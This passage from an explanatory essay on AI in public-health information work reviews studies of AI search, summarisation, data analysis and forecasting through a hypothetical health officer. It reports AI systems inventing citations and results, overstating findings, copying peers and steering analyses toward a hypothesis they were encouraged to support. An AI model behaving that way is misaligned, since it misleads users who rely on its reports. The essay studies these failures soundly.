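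In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, the researchers coloured figures according to the probability the model had assigned them. On the difficult pair, 26% of people without colours chose correctly. This rose to 53% when low-probability figures appeared in red, and to 58% when high-probability figures also appeared in green. People who saw red figures made more follow-up queries. The researchers had arranged for those queries to draw on accurate measurements, so checking helped more than it often would in practice.

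These models are now far out of date, so the experiments are poor evidence of how often current tools make mistakes, but better evidence of how people behave when a usually accurate tool makes one. The remedy that worked was to have software colour doubtful figures red, but this can't show that a report is missing, which matters when collecting information.

Outside the laboratory, people seem to do little to check AI answers. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center analysis in which Google users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when they saw an AI summary, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The summaries may not cause this difference, because people may get them mostly for simple questions that need no further reading. Aral and colleagues also cite a large experiment in which adding links and citations raised people's trust in AI search results even when the links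 were wrong or invented.

### Errors in news answers and citations

Such systems make errors often enough when collecting information that their answers are worth checking. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

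A single AI answer can contain several faults. When Radio France asked Gemini about a gesture by Elon Musk, Gemini presented remarks from a satirical radio segment as fact. It also linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information in the answer. A reader could have discovered the mismatch by following the link, but would have needed to know the programme to recognise the satire.

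The study also gives evidence on how well assistants update their information. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the number of people killed in the Myanmar earthquake, a figure that kept changing, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Most of the officer's questions are about changing information, since she needs this week's case count rather than last month's.

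These results are a limited guide to present systems. The answers date from May and June 2025, and the assistants were asked to use the broadcasters' own material where possible. The journalists were also judging how the assistants treated their own employers' work. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The 14% figure for missing context comes closest to measuring omissions, which the journalists could identify because they knew the stories.

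Researchers who audit citations check separately whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. To check the first, Rao and colleagues tested the web addresses that ten models and agents had cited. If an address did not work, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and counted the address as invented if there was none. They counted between 3% and 13% of addresses as invented, depending on the system. This method can count a real page as invented if the archive never saved it.

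Research agents did worse than search-augmented models in this audit, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%, but nearly all of the difference came from one product. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 13.3% and gave about 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the simpler models. The audit therefore provides little evidence that many-step research inherently leads to invented sources.

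Invented addresses are also the easier fault to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, and the share of dead links fell below 1% for each. A smaller model called the same tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. A link checker can show that a page exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it.

Citing real sources that do not support the claim may now be a bigger problem than inventing sources. In an audit of 4,863 citations by biomedical agents, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that only 0.7% were invented, while 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. *BizSage* (2026) found that about 40% of a rival agent's valid citations came from unrelated fields. *BizSage* was comparing competitors with its own system, which invented none of its 894 citations, so an independent audit would carry more weight. *ReportBench* (2025) had already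 found both problems in leading research agents, which made claims that departed from their sources and linked to pages that did not exist.

Later searches can pick up invented references. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a large audit that estimated there were about 146,000 of them in preprints and journal articles from 2025 alone. A pipeline that follows citations needs to check that each record is real before screening it. The first agent in AutoAnalysis verifies the title, authors and other details of each paper.

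### Logs, samples and second searches

Link checkers and citation audits check only the sources that a system has shown. The most basic way to find the sources it omitted is to keep a log. AutoAnalysis keeps a table with a row for every candidate paper, recording where the paper came from, when it arrived, and the decision and reason at each step. With a similar log, the officer could look up a clinic and see that its report arrived on Monday and that the filter dropped it as a skin complaint.

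*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a log of a research agent's actions is not enough, because each key claim needs a link to the specific evidence for it. This is true for wrong claims, since a list of two hundred visited pages does not show which page a particular sentence relies on. A log is more useful for finding omissions. Even perfect links would not show the officer the clinic's report, because no claim used it, but a log that includes rejected items would contain it. The log also needs to include items that the agent saw but never opened.

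There are too many rows to read all 15,495, so the next step is to sample the rejected ones. The AutoAnalysis screening agent rejected 13,092 records. Suppose a reviewer draws 30 of these at random and finds that every rejection was correct. If a share *w* of all the rejections were wrong, the probability of this result would be (1 − *w*)³⁰, which is still 5% when *w* is just under 0.1. At 95% confidence, the reviewer therefore can't rule out that more than 1,200 rejections were wrong. With a sample of 300 and no errors found, that number would fall to about 130.

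Sampling rejected reports helps the officer estimate how often the filter misses things, which she needs to know to interpret a lack of reports, but it is a poor way to find one crucial report. If the filter rejects 200 reports a week and she reads 20 of them at random, she has a one in ten chance of finding the clinic's report. She can improve her chances by reading mostly borderline rejections, but that sample no longer gives a simple estimate of the overall error rate.

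A second search can recover items that never reached the log, and *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* provides some evidence of how much it might add. Its two search methods each answered 133 of the 540 questions correctly, but only 73 of those questions were the same. Running both would have given the user a correct answer to 193 questions, 60 more than either method alone, although the user would still have had to work out which answer to believe.

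The overlap between two searches can also be used to estimate how many reports both missed. Suppose one search finds 40 relevant reports, another finds 30, and 24 are in both. The second search found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the relevant reports, there must be about 50 in total. The two searches together found 46, so both missed about four.

This estimate depends on the searches being independent. If both use the same index or overlook the same wording, their results will overlap too much and the estimate of missing reports will be too low. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. Even different language models will miss the same reports if they query a database that lacks them. For the officer, telephoning a few clinics each week may be a better second search than using another AI product, because it relies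 on neither the software nor the electronic records.

The officer can also have software check for omissions. Fox and colleagues tried this with medical notes. Their AI reviewer was better at detecting omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, though the better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with a missing fact. The officer's check is simpler because she can list the ten clinics in advance and have the screen show "9 of 10 reports received", with the name of the missing clinic. The count should include every report that arrives, before any filtering, and the screen should show separately how many the filter has dropped. The list only covers sources that somebody thought to include, so an early warning from a school or a pharmacy would still go unnoticed.

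## Analysing information

Analysing turns the clinics' reports into an assessment of the current situation, such as "there is an outbreak in the north". The officer needs this assessment even if every report arrives and the filter drops none. The software may summarise the reports, classify each district as affected or clear, combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement, or estimate what caused a rise in cases.

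Analysis, unlike collecting, adds no new data. Unlike forecasting, it concerns things that already exist or have happened, so its conclusions can usually be checked by observation. Causal estimates are harder to check. Suppose the department closed a swimming pool in May and cases fell in June. Whether the closure caused the fall is a question about the past, so answering it is analysis. But the answer depends on how many people would have fallen ill if the pool had stayed open, and no record contains that number. The officer can therefore check the causal claim only by examining the assumptions behind it.

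### False alarms

Suppose the software classifies 200 districts, ten of which (5%) have an outbreak. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the districts with an outbreak. Its specificity is also 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the other districts unflagged.

| | Outbreak | No outbreak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 171 | 172 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

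Only 9 of the 28 alarms (32%) are right. The supplier can truthfully advertise the software as 90% accurate, because it classifies 180 of the 200 districts correctly, but an officer looking at a flagged district needs the 32% figure. That figure depends on how common outbreaks are as well as on the software. If only 1% of districts had an outbreak, about 8% of the alarms would be right.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be a good reason to act. If the costs in each district are those of the vaccine case, the officer's threshold is 20%, so a probability of 32% justifies buying. The same probability would not be enough in the neighbouring department, where the threshold is 40%. Neither officer can make this comparison from the map alone, because a red mark looks the same whether the probability is 8%, 32% or 95%.

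The officer can also check an alarm before she acts on it. Suppose she can find out whether it is right with a 20-minute call to the local hospital. She then spends 1 million on vaccine only in the 32% of cases where the alarm is right, which saves about 680,000 per alarm on average compared with buying without calling. Calling about all 28 alarms takes a little over nine hours, compared with 67 hours for all 200 districts. However, if she calls only about the alarms, she will miss the one outbreak that the software did not flag.

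### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can lose uncertainty by leaving out the words that expressed it. Suppose a vaccine protected 70% of the adults in a trial. The summary "The vaccine protects adults" drops the number and extends the result from the participants to adults in general. "Doctors should offer the vaccine" turns the result into a recommendation.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined whether 4,900 summaries by ten language models drew broader conclusions than the research they summarised. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, put a result in the present tense or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts.

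Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies often made their summaries worse. The number rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, though it fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

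Their standard is strict, because it counts a change to the present tense as an overgeneralisation even when the evidence supports the wider claim. The newest model tested dates from early 2025, so the numbers are a poor guide to current models. Still, the result for the accuracy prompt is a reason to check a summary against its source even when the model has been told to be careful.

### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

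A statistical result also depends on choices that can't be seen in the final figure. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in four European leagues and all the referees they had played under in their careers.

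The teams expressed their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a higher number means more red cards for dark-skinned players. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. They also differed in how they accounted for some referees giving more red cards than others. Teams disagreed, for example, about whether to control for a player's club. The data listed only the club he played for when the researchers obtained it, but his red cards came from his whole career, and he might have changed clubs several times. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor other teams' ratings of their methods explained much of the variation in results.

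The teams disagreed less than the range of their estimates suggests. The highest estimate, 2.93, had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so that team's analysis was compatible with a large effect in either direction. Twenty-four of the 29 estimates lay between 1 and 1.5, and no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The teams mostly agreed that any effect was modest, but disagreed about whether the evidence for it was strong enough. A football association that had commissioned only one of these analyses would still have had about a one in three chance of hearing that there was no significant effect.

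### AI analysts

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the test with AI agents, using the football data and two other datasets. They ran four language models 4,946 times in all, with five versions of the instructions. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity. The results of the remaining analyses still differed, and for a dataset on television news and political views, they differed even in the direction of the effect.

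When Bertran and colleagues openly encouraged the agent to search for an analysis that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that supported it was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. Auditing reduced this gap but did not eliminate it. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest effect. An officer is therefore better off asking whether the swimming pool caused the outbreak than asking for evidence that it did.

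Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, traced disagreements to particular analytical choices. They gave 150 agents ten years of trading data for one investment fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6% a year. Both answers can be correct, because if the share price rises, the dollar value of trading can grow even as fewer shares change hands. The officer could have the same problem with her case counts. If clinics test twice as many people and find 50% more cases, the proportion of positive tests has fallen by a quarter.

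The spread of results barely changed when the agents reviewed one another's work. Gao and Xiao then showed them the five top-rated reports. On the question about volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. This looks much more like copying than deciding which measure was better.

Asking the same model again may also give too narrow a range of answers. Of the agents built on one Anthropic model, 87% chose the same type of measure for how efficient the market was, while all those built on another chose a different type. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results can differ even between runs with identical settings, and recommends many runs with models from at least two providers. Even this may miss options that people would consider. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line, whereas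 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had calculated relative changes. However, the wording of the agents' instructions may have favoured a trend line.

### Showing separate assessments

Software that combines several kinds of evidence can also show the result from each kind alone, which should help users judge when to trust the combined result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 240 non-professionals from Germany and Austria who had experience buying or assessing used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high.

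The participants saw photographs, specifications and a price for each car, along with AI advice. The researchers had asked GPT-5.1 for one verdict based on the photographs, another based on the specifications and a combined verdict based on both. Three car experts had independently decided the right answers. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time.

The experiment had four conditions, with 60 people assigned to each. The conditions differed in whether people saw the separate verdicts and whether the verdicts came with written explanations.

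| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Combined verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Across the conditions with and without explanations, showing separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but reduced correction of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, so people followed the AI more often whether or not it was right. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not significantly change correction of wrong advice (40.0% without them and 37.7% with them).

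Separate verdicts increased the share of correct decisions by about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Any such gain depends on the AI being right most of the time. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, they would lose more from the wrong advice they failed to correct than they gained from the right advice they accepted. Even the most successful group decided correctly less than 75% of the time, the rate it would have achieved by always following the combined verdict.

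Showing people the two separate verdicts changed their behaviour almost only for cars on which the verdicts agreed. For these cars, the share of right advice that people accepted rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong advice that they corrected fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. The combined verdict was right equally often whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so their agreement was no evidence that it was correct.

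Agreement between assessments is good evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose a second detector, with the same sensitivity and specificity as the first, also flags one of the officer's districts. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the probability of an outbreak there rises from 32% to 81%. If the second detector is a copy of the first and uses the same data, it will always repeat the alarm, so the probability stays at 32%. The two verdicts on each car were based on different evidence but came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes.

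Mishra and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing separate assessments only when they conflict and telling users what a conflict implies about reliability. Participants never learned which of their decisions were right, so the experiment cannot show whether people would learn to treat conflicts as a warning in a system where they do predict errors.

### Evidence that people overlook

Separate verdicts show how the software interpreted the evidence, but not what evidence it missed, and a finished analysis may make the user less likely to look for it. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), Levy, Agrawal and colleagues had 18 clinicians mark medical concepts in patients' notes and match them to standard terms. The clinicians generally learned when to rely on the software's suggestions and when to use their own judgement. But when the software had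 already filled in the annotations, they accepted some improper ones and added fewer of their own.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a language model to look for evidence that an existing recommendation leaves out. The model receives the recommendation and a text, such as a radiologist's report, and lists findings from the text that could improve the decision. This is analysis, because the user already has the text. The value of a finding is a difference between two expected payoffs:

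value = payoff of the best decision given the recommendation and the finding − payoff of the best decision given the recommendation alone

An example of such a value is the 190,000 a year that clinic reports of a rash were worth to the officer. Guo and colleagues estimated such values from past cases with known outcomes. They then rewarded the model for listing valuable findings, but only those that appeared in the text, so that it would not learn to invent them.

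In a test of the system, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The right answer was the majority view of a large group of annotators, and everyone saw a recommendation based on the views of one demographic group. People were correct 49.8% of the time with the recommendation alone and 60.9% of the time when they also saw the system's findings. When they saw direct predictions from another model, trained to predict the right answer, instead of the findings, they were correct 48.2% of the time, even though these predictions were in principle at least as informative as the findings.

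People in this experiment seem to have been helped more by having something in the text pointed out than by getting another verdict. The evidence comes from one task, in which people without help did no better than chance, so it may not apply to experts. Guo and colleagues also showed findings about heart patients to two physicians, who considered most of the findings relevant. One physician noticed that the system had missed a patient's history of cardiac problems. Because the method cannot reliably estimate the value of findings that are rare in the training cases, it discards them, and so it could miss an unfamiliar rash.

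### Checking an analysis and what it costs

The simplest way to check a summary is to read its sources. If each of the ten clinics' reports takes the officer five minutes, she can compare them all with the summary in less than an hour. She might find that "three possible cases" has become "three cases", or that the summary has left out the rash. Reading only the passages behind the claims that affect her decision is quicker, but she would probably not notice that the rash had been left out.

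Rerunning the analysis shows whether the result is stable, and takes more computer time than human time. Gao and Xiao's experiment with 150 agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, even though each agent analysed the data and then revised its work twice. The human study they modelled it on took the equivalent of 27 years of work. The officer can learn little from a rerun about errors that every run shares, such as a clinic's duplicated records.

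She can also change one assumption at a time to see which ones the result depends on. Gao and Xiao built a system that does this for published research. One agent lists the choices that the researchers could have made, and another excludes invalid options before anyone has seen their results. A third agent runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the third agent's code. For ten published papers, the median cost was $56 per paper, and the median agent time was 3.2 hours.

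The system reproduced the original estimates in all ten papers, but some conclusions held under more of the alternative choices than others. A combination of choices supported the published conclusion if the effect had the same direction and was statistically significant. In two papers, no combination did so, while for one result in another paper, 78% did. In one case, the conclusion held in 58% of the combinations that used the paper's definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. A reader of that paper can focus on whether the definition is good, which takes knowledge of the subject rather than more computing.

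These percentages depend on which choices the agents list and which they consider valid. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that when Bertran and colleagues classified their agents' choices with a fixed list, about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered did not fit the list. One of the choices missing from the list changed a conclusion. A result that holds under every listed alternative may therefore still depend on a choice that nobody thought to vary.

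The officer needs to resolve a disagreement between analyses only if it could change her decision. If reasonable assumptions give probabilities of an outbreak in a district from 0.25 to 0.6, the whole range is above her threshold of 0.2, and more reruns would only delay the order. If the range is 0.1 to 0.35, it is worth taking the afternoon to find the assumption that moves the result across the threshold, though a call to the hospital may resolve the question sooner.

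## Forecasting

The officer can call the hospital to check whether patients are ill today, but has to decide about the vaccine before anyone can check a forecast. A probabilistic forecast gives the probability that a specified event will happen by a specified date, such as a probability of 0.30 that the region will have at least 20 confirmed cases by 31 March. Without the case count and the date, people could disagree afterwards about whether the event had happened.

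### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated system gives many events a probability of 0.3, about 30% of them happen. But a system can be well calibrated and still not very useful. Suppose three of ten districts will have an outbreak. System A gives every district 0.3. System B gives 0.6 to five districts, including the three that will have an outbreak, and 0 to the rest. Both systems are perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.2, however, the officer would buy vaccine for all ten districts if she used A, at a cost of 10 million, but for only five if she used B. The three affected districts get vaccine either way, so B saves 5 million.

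The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy in this field, does separate the two systems. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, define it as the average squared difference between each forecast *p* and its outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

- System A: [3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 7 × (0.3 − 0)²] / 10 = (1.47 + 0.63) / 10 = 0.21
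- System B: [3 × (0.6 − 1)² + 2 × (0.6 − 0)² + 5 × 0²] / 10 = (0.48 + 0.72) / 10 = 0.12

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes the probability is 0.3 can expect a score of 0.21 if she reports 0.3, but 0.25 if she reports 0.1.

A forecaster's score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Anyone can score close to 0 on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so a fair comparison requires giving all forecasters the same questions or correcting for differences in difficulty.

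### From a question to a probability

Alur and colleagues distinguish two kinds of forecasting. Statistical forecasting fits a mathematical model to structured data, such as weekly case counts. Judgmental forecasting draws on material that is hard to put in a table, such as a news report of an unfamiliar rash at a school. Most recent AI forecasters are language models that make judgmental forecasts. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of such systems, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) find no established evidence that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised models do. To forecast case counts, the officer may therefore do better with an ordinary epidemic model, and use a language model to find news that the counts don't yet reflect.

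In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) asked one of these systems, from the company FutureSearch, how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used several agents to research different parts of the question. After five minutes and $8, it answered 7%, citing 212 sources. The answer was low because the science, the approval of new products and their use by the public, among other things, would all have to go right.

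Breaking a question into parts helps when the parts are easier to research than the whole. The officer's system might estimate a 0.6 probability that a virus reaches the region and a 0.5 probability that it causes an outbreak once there. Multiplying these gives a 0.30 probability that the virus arrives and causes an outbreak. The second estimate must be conditional on the virus arriving, because a general estimate of outbreaks would already include the chance that it never arrives.

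The instructions for each part can be simple. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, enters its own bots. Before giving a probability, each bot must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could fail to happen and one way it could happen. The instructions also include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

In AIA Forecaster, a more elaborate system from the investment firm Bridgewater, several agents research the same question separately, and each chooses its next search based on what it has found. On one set of questions, choosing searches this way improved the Brier score from 0.123 without search to 0.114. When the model instead wrote three queries in advance, using the same search provider, the score was 0.117.

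The agents' answers vary a good deal from run to run. One agent may miss an important article, and another may start from the wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened before). Averaging the runs removes some of this variation. Alur and colleagues also tried having a language model read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, but it did worse than the simple average because it gave outliers too much weight. A supervising agent worked better. It looked for disagreements between the runs and searched for facts to settle them.

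The last step is a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that language models produce forecasts too close to 0.5, for example 0.6 when 0.85 would be right. They correct this with Platt scaling, which moves forecasts away from 0.5 by an amount estimated from past questions. In its simplest form, the method raises the odds of the event to a power greater than 1.

This correction can change the officer's decision. A forecast of 0.30 has odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Raising the odds to the power 1.5 gives a probability of 0.22, so she should still buy the vaccine, but raising them to the power 2 gives 0.16, so she should not. Both powers are invented for this example, but a real system also has to use one, and a power estimated from questions about elections and share prices may be wrong for outbreaks. The officer should be able to see the forecast both before and after the correction.

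According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots averaged several forecasts, corrected them afterwards and capped the most extreme ones. The winners also used more research sources, 1.7 on average compared with 1.0 for the other bots. These are correlations, and the bots may have won because of other things that skilled developers do well.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

AI forecasters have improved quickly. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that the leading models were still behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Three contests from 2026 suggest that the best AI systems have roughly caught up, but each tests something different.

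The Metaculus Cup is an open competition with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and that other AI systems took second and fifth place. One question, close to the officer's work, was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. The winning system's developer said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

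This result shows that AI systems can beat the people who happened to enter, but those people are not necessarily the best human forecasters. With hundreds of entrants, luck may also have helped the winner. The cup gives the most points to those who stay closest to the right answer for longest, which suits a bot that can revise its forecasts at any hour. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, although he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

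ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported in July that several AI systems were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, a test of the hypothesis that it and superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. This result is compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference in either direction.

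The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to correct for differences in difficulty, and it acknowledges that this correction becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but working largely alone and rarely updating do make the human forecasts weaker than they could be.

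Half of the questions in each round of ForecastBench come from forecasting platforms, and many entrants see the current market or crowd probability before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 entries with those probabilities. It found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and that, after correcting for the number of tests, none was demonstrably more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. An entrant can thus score well on these questions largely by repeating the market or crowd probability.

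The officer has no market price for an outbreak in her region, so she needs to know how well a system forecasts without one. Alur and colleagues tested this on 76 market questions. When AIA Forecaster could search but not see the market price, its Brier score was 0.085, better than the 0.096 for the price alone, so its accuracy on these questions didn't depend on copying the price. With both search and the price, it scored 0.075. On a larger and harder set of market questions, however, it did worse than the market, scoring 0.126 against 0.111.

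Those figures come from backtesting, in which a system "forecasts" events that have already happened. A search for an old share price can bring up an article that reveals the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked such information, and they found similar accuracy in a small test on live markets. *AI forecasting in 2026* calls backtesting too error-prone to settle whether any bot matches a superforecaster, and recommends live contests instead.

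FutureEval, another Metaculus contest, is live. In the spring round, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten leading bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and chose the bot team by its results on other questions, so the team could not score well by copying or by being picked afterwards. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

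Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, that the professionals beat the bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer round. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. The summer round is the best evidence that the gap has nearly closed, because both sides faced the same questions at the same time.

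This still doesn't show that the bots and the professionals are equally good. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) put the bots' average score against the professionals at −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Even with 99 questions, that interval allows for a clear lead on either side. No single bot did as well as the bot team. When Wilson ranked everyone individually in the summer round, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. Adding weaker bots to the team did not help either, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

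An officer who buys one product gets one bot, which may have no record of forecasting local outbreaks. The contests also provide little evidence about forecasts over several years, because the Metaculus Cup lasts only four months. AI has a clearer advantage in price. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. A small health department could never have afforded a weekly superforecast for each district, so without AI it would realistically have to guess the answers to many of its questions.

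### People who forecast with AI

The officer may use an AI forecaster to improve her own forecast rather than replace it. Schoenegger and colleagues tested this in 2024, with models that are now old. People forecast more accurately with a language model that gave probabilities than with a weaker assistant that gave none, even when the researchers had prompted the stronger model to be overconfident. The experiment shows that imperfect advice can help ordinary forecasters, but not that they can improve on a model that already forecasts better than they do.

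A small study from Berkeley, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), looks at that harder case. Ming put 78 people into teams of three, some with a language model and some without, and had them forecast questions from a prediction market. She analysed 77 of the participants individually and sorted those with AI into three groups by how they had used it. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100.

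| Forecasters | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

Ming concludes that the value of AI depends on how people work with it, and that the best group shared traits such as curiosity and intellectual humility. She writes that this group matched or beat the market, but its score of 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5. The people who used AI to check a guess would have done better by answering 0.5 to every question, which would have scored 25.

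These differences are large enough to take seriously, but the evidence for them is too weak to rely on. Ming sorted people into groups after watching them work, so the same qualities may have led people both to reason carefully and to forecast well. Each of the two smaller groups had nine people, who could have come from as few as three teams. She also excluded one person for having a Brier score below zero, which is impossible for an average of squares and suggests an error in the data. Ming calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one.

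A comparison that doesn't depend on the sorting is less dramatic. The 42 people with AI had an average score of about 13.6, calculated from the figures above, compared with 14.7 for people without it and 5.5 for the AI alone. On average, most of the AI's advantage disappeared when people used it. An officer in the same position would probably have forecast better by copying the AI's forecast.

If many people copy AI forecasts, though, they may all make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 settled questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without letting them search. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters' errors in earlier research that Spiro cites.

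Averaging forecasts helps less when the forecasters' errors are more correlated. If the errors of *n* forecasters have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of *r*, the variance of their average error is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times that of a single forecaster's error. With three forecasters, averaging reduces the variance by 15% if the correlation is 0.77 and by 53% if it is 0.2.

Some of the 0.77 correlation reflects events that nobody could have foreseen. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, even if their reasoning had nothing in common. Two people who independently answered 0.5 to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. A fair comparison with people would therefore use the same questions.

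Spiro also looked for signs that such errors had spread to human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but their movement towards the truth accounted for this shift. This is weak evidence that the errors had not spread, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Metaculus users are also more skilled than most people who might consult a chatbot.

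### The case for deferring to the forecast

If the system forecasts better than the officer, she has a good reason to accept its forecast and do what it implies. People often make an accurate forecast worse by adjusting it, and an officer who overrides the system whenever she feels uneasy may do the same. But it takes several more assumptions to conclude that she should follow the system.

A forecasting system can be more accurate overall and still lead to worse decisions. Suppose outbreaks occur in a quarter of districts of one type. One system gives these districts a probability of 0.15 and another gives them 0.45. The expected Brier scores are about 0.20 and 0.23, so the first system is more accurate. But the officer should buy vaccine for these districts, because 0.25 is above her threshold of 0.2, and only the second system leads her to do so. Following the first system costs her an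 average of 250,000 more per district.

She may also have information that the system lacks, such as the contents of a clinic's letter. A forecaster with extra information can improve the combined result even if it is less accurate on its own. Alur and colleagues found that AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the market on the harder set of market questions, but that the two combined were more accurate than the market alone. This supports adding the officer's evidence to the forecast, ideally by giving the system the letter and running it again, but it doesn't support adjusting the number by instinct.

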